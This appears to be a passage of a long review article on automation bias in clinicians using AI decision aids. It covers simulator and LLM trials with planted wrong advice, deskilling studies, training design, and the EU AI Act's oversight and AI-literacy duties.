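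A clinician therefore also needs to look for findings that contradict the advice, even when the advice seems right. This means asking what the patient would have if the tool were wrong, and whether anyone has looked for it. Conti and colleagues describe a radiologist in a busy screening session who sees no marks from the software and signs the mammogram off as negative. Both the software and the radiologist have missed a small mass with spiky edges, and the radiologist needed to search the image. In another of their examples, the radiologist notices faint spikes around a lesion but drops the concern because the AI gives it a low score. This radiologist had already found evidence against the advice and needed to trust it.

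This habit depends on medical knowledge because, as one of the German trainees pointed out, noticing an error requires knowing something about the subject. Most of those interviewed had come across invented facts or references in AI answers, and they commonly checked answers against guidelines. Checking a guideline is better than asking the same chatbot again, since the chatbot may repeat the mistake.

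When the tool and the bedside findings disagree, the clinician should pause before choosing. People under time pressure tend to go with whichever answer feels right, and a pause gives them time to ask whether the tool was given all the relevant facts and whether it suits this patient. Heslin stresses that a disagreement need not mean anyone has made an error. In one of her hypothetical cases, a resident wants to treat a 68-year-old man with pneumonia at home, but software that analyzed his X-ray recommends admission and estimates a 23% chance that home treatment will fail. The resident might accept that figure and still think home treatment reasonable if the patient has family nearby and can return quickly. The disagreement would then be about how much risk to accept, and the patient should have a say in that.

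Clinicians in an emergency department cannot pause over every alert. Pausing makes more sense when a wrong choice would be serious and a few minutes' delay would not harm the patient. Often a further test is better than accepting either the clinician's or the tool's original answer.

Practice with deliberately planted errors lets clinicians see a tool fail, which they might not knowingly do in months of ordinary work. Health Education England notes that users grow less critical of a tool that works well, especially if its failures are rare or nobody reports them. Warm describes a simulation for trainee nurse anaesthetists in which an automatic controller of blood pressure and circulation occasionally loses its incoming data. The trainees learn which signs should make them take over. A session in which every suggestion is wrong would teach clinicians to reject everything, so teachers should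 mix in correct advice that contradicts the answer clinicians are likely to reach first.

Debriefing, a discussion of what people did and why, shows whether a correct answer came from good reasoning or luck. A resident who rejects wrong advice because they generally dislike computers gets the right answer but still needs correcting. Changing one's mind after advice is not a failure in itself. Warm cites a British study in which general practitioners changed their prescription after advice in about 22.5% of cases and changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one in 5.2%, so fewer than a quarter of the changes were harmful reversals.

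Warm also suggests monthly hospital meetings about cases in which clinicians overrode the AI. These meetings would reveal some good and bad overrides but miss cases in which clinicians accepted wrong advice, so the hospital should also review cases in which everyone followed the tool and the patient's diagnosis later changed.

### One simulated session

The following session is invented. It uses Heslin's questions and adapts her hypothetical case of a woman with chest pain. Six emergency medicine residents and an instructor have an hour to work through four paper cases with a fictional tool that rates the risk of a serious heart problem as low, intermediate or high.

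The instructor begins with a one-page description of the tool. Its developers tested it on adults with chest pain in two city hospitals. It uses age, the main complaint, the electrocardiogram (ECG) and a first test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, but not the physical examination. It flags 90% of patients who have a serious heart problem and 30% of those who don't. The residents work out how often a flag is correct if 10 of every 100 such patients have a serious problem. The tool would flag 9 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so one flag in four would be correct. The instructor tells them that some of the advice in the session is wrong, but not how much.

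The first patient is a 52-year-old woman with sharp pain that changes with position and returns when the doctor presses on her chest. Her ECG and troponin are normal. Working alone, each resident writes down a plan and their confidence in it. Five would send her home with a follow-up appointment. The residents then see the tool's rating of intermediate and its recommendation to admit her. After two minutes to think, they write a second answer, and two of the five switch to admission.

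One of the two explains that the tool "must have picked something up". The instructor asks what that could have been, and the group goes through the page. The tool had no access to the finding that pressing on the chest reproduced the pain. The instructor then reveals that the rating was a deliberately planted error and that the specialists who prepared the case had agreed on discharge. A resident who kept the right plan also has to explain it and say what would have changed it.

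The next case is a 63-year-old man with diabetes and a burning discomfort after meals. His first ECG and troponin are normal, and four residents write "reflux". The tool rates him as high risk. With the last case in mind, three residents stay with reflux. The instructor then tells them that a second troponin test was raised. They discuss why diabetes can make a heart attack feel unusual, and why repeating the test would have been a sensible response to the disagreement.

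The third patient is a 74-year-old woman who is breathless but has no chest pain, and the tool rates her as low risk. Three residents noted a subtle abnormality on her ECG before seeing the rating, and one of them now calls it insignificant. Another remembers that the developers tested the tool only on people with chest pain, so the low rating is weak evidence about her. With the fourth patient, the tool and all six residents agree and are right. The instructor includes him so that the residents don't learn to expect the tool to be wrong every time.

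In the last 15 minutes, the instructor displays the group's first and final answers without names. Each resident picks one answer they changed or refused to change and explains why. They also draft one sentence for the patient's record and another for the patient. The instructor ends by telling them that wrong advice was far more common in the session than it should be at work. The answers are useful for discussion, but four cases are too few to judge any resident.

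### Should clinicians learn to work unaided first?

To practice any of these habits, clinicians must be able to form a reasonable opinion without the tool. Warm wants students to do the difficult work themselves before they consult the tool, for example by writing a patient note and then comparing it with an AI draft. He fears that people who only supervise machines will be unable to take over when the machines fail.

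A Polish study of colonoscopy suggests that even experienced doctors might lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that introduced software which marks possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Sánchez reports that the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648) among 19 experienced endoscopists. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

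The design cannot show that the software caused the fall, because patients, staffing or the season might have changed between the two periods and Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison centres without AI. The Hospitalist reports that, once the software had arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. That makes it less likely that doctors saved the unassisted examinations for unusual patients, but it does not make patients before and after the introduction comparable. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could be a sign of lost skill, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

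A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rough substitute for the adenoma rate.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
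|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the software. They seem to have kept part of the gain after it was turned off, but by then they were also seeing fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom polyps were found less often in the study. After adjustment for such differences, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so it isn't clear that the software taught them anything.

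Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds after removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure was 0.69, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian trial also had a fixed order of phases and very few doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

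Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study compared people who learned unaided with people who learned with AI from the start. Even the less experienced participants in the Norwegian study had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. The case for learning unaided first rests mainly on the argument that people cannot defend a correct judgment they were unable to make. That argument justifies some unaided practice in every training programme, but it does not establish how much is needed or when to introduce the tool.

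### What medical schools and accreditors require

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits American MD programmes, has moved towards requiring some teaching about AI. Its *Standard 7 Proposed Changes Table* (2025) would have schools teach the "appropriate use of artificial intelligence", along with other new technologies, in diagnosing patients and managing their care. After considering edits, the LCME approved a final revision in 2026 for its 2027–28 rules. Under the proposed wording, schools could decide for themselves what appropriate use means. The wording does not mention automation bias, and a school could satisfy it without giving students a wrong AI suggestion to resist.

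Many schools had started teaching AI before any such rule. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* reports that the share of American and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. "In the curriculum" can mean an optional course, so a student at one of these schools may graduate without having studied AI. AAMC slides with preliminary results from the same survey show that, of 167 schools, 55 covered AI in required teaching and 63 in electives, with some doing both.

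The AAMC has since published national competencies for students, residents and practising doctors, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. Schools and training programmes can use them as a framework, but they are not an accreditation rule. The American Medical Association's *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* reports that the association's delegates also backed a policy supporting model learning objectives, teaching toolkits and courses for doctors already in practice.

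Teaching about AI can lag well behind its use among doctors in specialist training. Fifteen of the 17 German trainees used AI at least several times a week, mostly through free applications on their own devices, yet they reported no structured teaching about it. German specialist training has no compulsory institutional courses that could include the subject. Some specialties have written their own guidance, and Pedersen and colleagues mention a curriculum on the safe use of AI from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy.

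### Crowded curricula and changing tools

Medical students already have more to learn than their courses can cover, so an hour on decision aids takes time from something else. The tools also change quickly, so a student who memorises one product's error rates in the second year may never use that version as a doctor.

Clinicians should be taught what will still apply to the next product, such as the arithmetic of rare diseases and the habit of recording their own answer before seeing the tool's. Much of this fits into existing teaching. A tutor who already discusses a patient with chest pain can add a tool's suggestion halfway through, and Heslin intends her questions for short exchanges during ordinary supervision. The hospital that uses a product should provide the information specific to it, because someone there can revise the one-page description whenever the software changes.

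This saves less time than it seems to. Supervisors need to learn the material before they can teach it, and Heslin's plan includes training for them. One session is also unlikely to be enough for a habit that people must keep up under pressure. *AI-PACE* (2026), a review of 23 papers on AI teaching for American medical students and doctors, included continuity across the stages of training in its criteria for a good curriculum. If a school has time for only one thing, a few cases with mixed right and wrong advice, repeated over the years, would be more useful than a lecture on how neural networks work, because a clinician who understands networks in general still can't see why one gave a particular patient a particular score.

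## Does training protect clinicians from wrong advice?

Training has reduced some automation bias errors in simulators, but whether it protects clinicians is still unknown. The best-known trials of physicians trained in AI gave the training to every participant, so they cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. The clearest comparisons of different kinds of training come from studies of students operating simulated aircraft and spacecraft.

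### Warning crews about automation bias

Skitka compared three sets of instructions in another flight-simulator experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. As before, the students knew that the monitoring aid could be wrong but the instruments could not. The researchers told one group that it could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that it had to. They told a third group to check every directive too, but also explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with each directive.

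During the flights the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to report six events.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, plus a briefing on automation bias | 2.59 |

Students who had the briefing followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those who were told only that they could check, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. An order to check made no reliable difference without the briefing, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or a second crew member.

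None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because a wrong directive on the screen can remind the student of the briefing and prompt a look at the gauge, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event. To catch a missed event, the student would have to keep watching four gauges while steering, and a few minutes of instruction do not make that easier.

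The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Ten years later, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* stated that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both can be true if "prevented" means eliminated, and a one-third reduction in errors would still be useful to a hospital.

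A hospital should not expect the same reduction, though. Skitka's students began flying soon after the briefing, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Their gauges were also always right, so a student could tell whether the aid was wrong by looking at one, whereas a doctor who re-examines a patient usually gets uncertain evidence. The experiment also counted only omission and commission errors, so it would not have detected whether the briefed students ignored more of the aid's correct directives.

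In a later experiment, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Here too, participants who had read about possible system errors checked the underlying information more thoroughly than those who had read only a general description. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more. This conflicts with a flight-simulator study the paper cites, in which making people responsible for their performance reduced the bias. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both.

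### Letting trainees see the automation fail

A trainee can also learn that a tool is fallible by watching it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this experience with a warning. They recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin, and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to fix it. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

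All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and needed cross-checking. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students. For the other half, it stayed silent on two of the ten, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed.

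The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The first time the aid failed to raise an alarm, students who had experienced missed alarms in training did much better than students who had only been warned about them. By the second time, the two groups did about equally well, probably because most of the warned students had just learned from the test that the aid could miss things, which is feedback clinicians may never get.

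Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from the aid's wrong diagnosis. Students who had seen missed alarms looked at about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the other students. But when the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings needed to verify it. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs.

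For a breast-screening unit, this would mean training radiologists on cancers that the software fails to mark as well as on false marks. A radiologist who has practised only on false marks may learn to question marks but still be less vigilant when there are none. That inference goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from about a dozen engineering students in each group.

Bahner and colleagues also found that about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings just beforehand. The other 20%, three or four people, had called up everything they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong and followed it anyway. These students also needed to understand what the readings meant, or to trust them.

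### The first Pakistani trial: access to an LLM

Researchers based mainly in Lahore have run three randomised trials with physicians who had taken a course on AI, but none of the trials compared them with physicians who had not taken such a course.

The first trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 licensed physicians. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours of training for everyone. The course covered using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. The researchers then randomly gave half the physicians access to the LLM and conventional resources, and the other half access to conventional resources only.

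Each physician had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Scores depended on more than a correct final diagnosis. According to Akhtar, physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps.

Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes a case. The researchers conclude that the result underscores the need for AI education, but both groups had received that education. The 27.5 points therefore measure the effect of access to the LLM among physicians who had taken the course, and the comparison doesn't show how much the course contributed to the gain, if anything.

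Comparing the results from Pakistan with those of an American trial that gave no course beforehand can't show whether an LLM helps only physicians who have learned to use it, because the trials differed in other ways. In the American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians also worked on vignettes with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 physicians scored 76% with the LLM and 74% without, a difference that could have been chance. Physicians in Pakistan scored only 42.6% unaided, so they had much more room to improve. The physicians and the conditions differed too, and any of these differences could explain the larger gain in Pakistan.

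In both trials the LLM did better alone than physicians did with its help. In Pakistan it scored about 83%, which was 11.5 points above the physicians who could consult it. Even after the course, physicians missed points they could have gained by using the LLM better. They may have rejected some of its good answers or written prompts that produced weaker ones. A course that taught only caution would not have solved either problem.

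### The second Pakistani trial: wrong advice in half the cases

In the second trial, the researchers planted errors in the LLM's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* first described the trial, which was published in NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

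Each physician again had 75 minutes for six vignettes. This time the researchers supplied ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which physicians could consult or ignore, alongside conventional resources. Twenty-two physicians received error-free recommendations for all six cases. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

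The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points. This average may greatly understate the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice, because it covers all six cases, including three in which both groups had correct advice. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the physicians who consulted it lost about 40 points on each case with a planted error.

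Physicians with 20 hours of training were still vulnerable to wrong advice, losing 14 points when they received it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accurately cites the trial as showing that training "did not eliminate automation bias". The trial does not show whether training reduced the bias, because we don't know how many points untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 30, the course prevented more than half the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. The trial also cannot rule out that the course made physicians more vulnerable, since spending many hours on getting good results from an LLM could make them more willing to trust one.

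The trial also does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because its control group received correct advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the gap between the groups includes both help that physicians did not receive and correct judgments that they gave up. In the first trial, physicians without an LLM scored 42.6%, far below the 73.3% scored by those who received flawed advice in the second. If the physicians and cases in the two trials were comparable, even flawed advice was better overall than none. But they may not have been comparable, and only a group without advice in the same trial could show whether this is true.

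A trial of medical students did include a group that saw no AI explanations. EndoAI (2026) reports that Da Teng and colleagues randomly assigned 111 junior students to correct explanations, misleading ones or none, with 37 in each group. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. Most of the gap between the correct and misleading groups therefore came from the harm done by misleading explanations. The first Pakistani trial suggests that this may not hold for physicians who gain a great deal from correct advice.

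### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In their reply to the second Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating the result as a failing peculiar to AI, since wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians too. They argue that how a physician should respond to advice depends on the relative accuracy of the physician and the AI, and on whether the two make mistakes on the same cases. Rodman also co-authored the American trial by Goh and colleagues.

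An invented example shows why both considerations matter. Suppose a clinician and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The more accurate of the two is wrong about 10, and the other is wrong about 20. The 10 may all be among the 20, or none of them may be.

| | Mistakes overlap | Mistakes do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool more accurate | They disagree on 10 patients, and the tool is right about all of them. The clinician should follow it. Both are wrong about 10 others. | They disagree on 30 patients, and the tool is right about 20. Following it every time leaves 10 mistakes, which a clinician who could recognise its errors would avoid. |
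| Clinician more accurate | They disagree on 10 patients, and the clinician is right about all of them. The clinician should ignore the tool. Both are wrong about 10 others. | They disagree on 30 patients, and the clinician is right about 20. Ignoring the tool every time leaves 10 mistakes, which a clinician who could recognise its good advice would avoid. |

Teaching clinicians to judge individual pieces of advice can help only if their mistakes and the tool's do not overlap completely. If they do, a simple rule to always follow or always ignore the tool works as well as the best judgment about each disagreement. The rule also leaves 10 patients for whom the clinician and the tool agree on a wrong answer, and only a fresh look at the patient or another test is likely to find these errors. Real tools fall somewhere between the two columns, so a hospital would need to compare its clinicians'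 mistakes with the tool's before deciding what to teach.

The objection is partly valid for the second Pakistani trial. Physicians have good reason to give considerable weight to advice from an LLM that outscores them when it works alone. The researchers falsified half of the advice, so a physician who gave it the weight that ChatGPT-4o's usual record justified would have made mistakes. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't prove undue influence.

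However, a source's good record does not excuse a clinician who ignores contrary evidence. If a vignette contains a finding that rules out the suggested diagnosis, the physician should reject the suggestion whoever made it. The comparison with a colleague also leaves out scale. A colleague's mistaken belief affects the patients they are asked about, while a fault in a widely used model can produce the same wrong suggestion in many hospitals at once.

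According to the summary *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan argue in BMJ Quality & Safety that researchers should ask whether a clinician working with an AI system reasons better than a clinician alone. The second Pakistani trial doesn't test this, because everyone in it worked with AI. In the first trial, physicians using the LLM easily outperformed those working alone but did worse than the LLM by itself, which suggests that Rodman and Zwaan's standard is fairly lenient.

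### Students who noticed the AI's influence

Trained users might at least notice when an AI system has changed their minds, and then check whether the change was sound. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on this from 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students worked on a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Afterwards they rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

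Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. The gains were greatest among students who had done badly at first. Regression to the mean would probably have produced some of that pattern without any AI.

Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably, which they consider consistent with automation bias. The ratings do not quite show this, because students were asked how much influence the AI had, and those who changed their rankings seem to have answered correctly. They could know that the chatbot had changed an answer without knowing whether the new answer was better.

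Feeling influenced can therefore usefully prompt students to check their answers, but it is a poor guide to whether a change was a mistake. If students treated every strong influence as suspect and went back to their first rankings, they would undo the losses of the 26 but also the gains of the 65. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led debriefing, where students could find out which of their changes were mistakes.

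All 185 students heard the lecture, so the study, like the Pakistani trials, does not show whether students would have done worse without it. No students ranked the diagnoses a second time without the chatbot, so some of the 26 might have abandoned a good answer even without its advice.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

A hospital can also show clinicians warnings as they make a decision, so that they don't have to rely on remembering a course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 72 AI-trained physicians in the third Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians evaluated six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations without warnings.

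The other group also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second rated the accuracy of the recommendation in each case, using a number and a coloured traffic light. The number was the average of assessments by three LLMs, which the trial's registration lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1.

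Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The second trial, which found a 14-point loss, used a different version of ChatGPT and a different control group, so the two results can't be combined to estimate how much of that loss the cues would recover.

The third trial comes closer than the other two to testing protection from wrong advice, since both of its groups faced the same planted errors. But both groups had been through AI training, so the trial tested the cues rather than the training. The result shows that the training had left room for improvement. It doesn't show which cue worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both.

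The general accuracy figure might help by itself. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined being pilots who smelled smoke. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. When the researchers stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, most students followed whichever was more reliable, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. People can apparently use reliability figures sensibly when they have both. A doctor looking at ChatGPT's test score usually has only one, because few doctors know how often their own diagnoses are right in similar cases.

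The traffic light probably did more, because it differed from case to case and so could help physicians identify the wrong recommendations. But it did this by giving them more advice, and the light is itself an opaque decision aid. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have judged the case no better than before, and may be just as ready to accept a wrong recommendation when the light is green.

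The lights will also work best on errors that other models can recognise. The researchers wrote the errors in the trial, so an LLM that knew the right diagnosis had a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes its own error, another model trained on similar material may make it too, and GPT-5.1 might have given the same advice it is rating. The lights would then tend to be green when a warning would matter most. A further trial could test this by using errors the models make themselves and reporting how physicians respond to wrong recommendations that get a green light.

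Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a cue that merely made physicians more suspicious could have raised their scores. The same suspicion would do more harm with a tool that was wrong once in 20 cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment on different ways of displaying AI advice, which was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. They were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Researchers who test a warning therefore need to report both shares.

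### Making clinicians answer first

Software can also withhold its advice until the clinician has entered a diagnosis, though answering first made little difference among the radiologists in Milan. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed each case before seeing an AI agent's suggestions, and they too sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

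Answering first carries another risk when the tool is an LLM, because the clinician's answer may influence the tool's output. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first with clinicians who gave their own diagnoses before seeing it. In a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, the AI's independent output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first. The AI's proposed next steps matched the clinician's completely in 52% of cases when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first.

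Some of the extra agreement might be useful, for instance if a clinician's good idea led the AI to a better recommendation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes both helpful and harmful influence. But a second opinion is worth less if it partly repeats the first. The clinician's answer makes the AI's mistakes overlap more with the clinician's own (see the table above), so fewer errors show up as disagreements. The clinicians in the trial did not seem to find the agreement less convincing. Of those who gave their opinion first, 97% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, about the same as the 96% in the other group.

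Hospitals could avoid this problem by recording the clinician's first answer where the LLM cannot access it. The software would produce its opinion from the case details alone, and only then display both answers side by side. The clinician could still bias the result by choosing which details to enter, especially when typing a summary of the patient into a chatbot.

### A trial that would isolate the effect of training

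A trial of training has to assign clinicians at random. Half would take the course, and the other half would spend the same number of hours on something else, such as ordinary practice in diagnosis, because 20 hours of working through cases might improve anyone's scores. If colleagues on the same ward were likely to share what they had learned, the researchers could assign whole hospitals instead of individuals.

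Every clinician would then work through a set of cases, with the advice on each randomly assigned to be right, wrong or absent. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows that withholding advice is practical. Each of the 228 physicians in that experiment made decisions on one randomly chosen case without the AI's advice. They chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 unaided decisions (47.1%), which provided a baseline for judging the advice.

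With these groups, researchers could separate the protection that training provides from what it costs:

- Protection = harm from wrong advice among untrained clinicians − harm from wrong advice among trained clinicians
- Cost = benefit of right advice among untrained clinicians − benefit of right advice among trained clinicians

Training can look successful in a trial that measures only resistance to wrong advice, even if it lowers overall accuracy. Suppose trained and untrained clinicians both score 60% without advice. Untrained clinicians score 40% with wrong advice and 80% with right advice, while trained clinicians score 50% and 72%. Relative to accuracy without advice, training has halved the harm from wrong advice, from 20 points to 10, but has also cut the benefit of right advice from 20 points to 12. If the tool is wrong in one case in ten, trained clinicians would gain 1 point overall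 from better resistance and lose 7.2 from missed help, leaving their accuracy 6.2 points below that of untrained clinicians.

The researchers would also need to record the physicians' first answers in some of the cases with wrong advice, to count harmful reversals. The physicians should not learn the error rate beforehand, and the wrong advice should include both real errors by the tool and planted ones.

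Such a trial would need to be larger than the Pakistani trials. Suppose untrained clinicians abandon 35% of their correct answers when the tool contradicts them, and training would reduce this to 25%. If every answer were independent, researchers would need about 330 informative cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But answers from the same clinician tend to be similar, which increases the number of cases needed. If the increase were 70% and each clinician supplied eight informative cases, the trial would need about 70 clinicians in each group. The second Pakistani trial had 22 in each group, and those who saw wrong advice supplied at most three informative cases each.

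The simulator studies suggest comparing two versions of the course, a briefing on automation bias and practice with a tool that really fails, sometimes by giving wrong answers and sometimes by staying silent. The test should include both kinds of failure, or it might not show that a course reduces commission errors but not omission errors. The researchers should test everyone again with new cases after about six months, because a hospital needs the protection to last long after the course ends.

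## Who can require training or withdraw access to a tool?

Hospitals have the most direct power over which clinicians use a decision aid, because they buy the software, control staff accounts and can discipline staff. Legislators and regulators mostly set duties for the companies that make the tools and the organisations that use them. Clinicians do not have to pass a test of susceptibility to automation bias under the EU's AI Act, the US device regulator's guidance, the Joint Commission's recommendations for American hospitals or the model hospital policy described below.

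| Who | What they require now | What they recommend, plan or could do |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislators | Suppliers and users of AI systems must support their staff's AI literacy | Duties on human oversight of high-risk systems begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers of software that counts as a medical device must follow device law | Advises makers of other decision aids what to tell users |
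| Licensing bodies | Doctors must practise competently, with or without software | Could investigate a doctor whose use of a tool endangered patients |
| Joint Commission | No AI training as of December 2025 | Recommends training suited to each role |
| Hospitals | Whatever their own policies and staff rules specify | Could make training or formal permission a condition of use |
| Insurers | Health insurers generally expect hospitals to hold accreditation | Malpractice insurers could make training a condition of cover |
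| Manufacturers | Customers must keep to the licence terms | Could write user training into the terms and instructions |

A medical licence covers a doctor's whole practice. A licensing body can suspend a dangerous doctor, but a hospital is better placed to stop a doctor from using one program.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a company that supplies an AI system is a provider and an organisation that uses one is a deployer, so a hospital is normally a deployer. Article 4 originally required both to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened that duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know and where they will use the system, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators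 explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. A hospital can therefore probably comply by offering a suitable course, without testing what anyone learned from it.

The Act's duties on human oversight are more specific, but they cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, but the article does not mention under-reliance.

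Article 14 places this duty on the provider and requires only awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers, and the difficulty of enforcing a duty of awareness. An inspector can check whether a manual warns radiologists about automation bias, but not whether they remember the warning at the end of a long shift. Awareness may also not be enough, since many of Skitka's students followed the monitoring aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

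The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not define the necessary competence or how to prove it. Hospitals must also use the system according to its instructions, which could give the manufacturer a good deal of control over access. If the instructions limited the tool to people who had completed a course, hospitals would have to respect that limit.

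Article 26 also requires a hospital to suspend a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if the hospital has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions. Suspension takes the tool away from everyone, and the article has no equivalent procedure for a single clinician who keeps following wrong advice.

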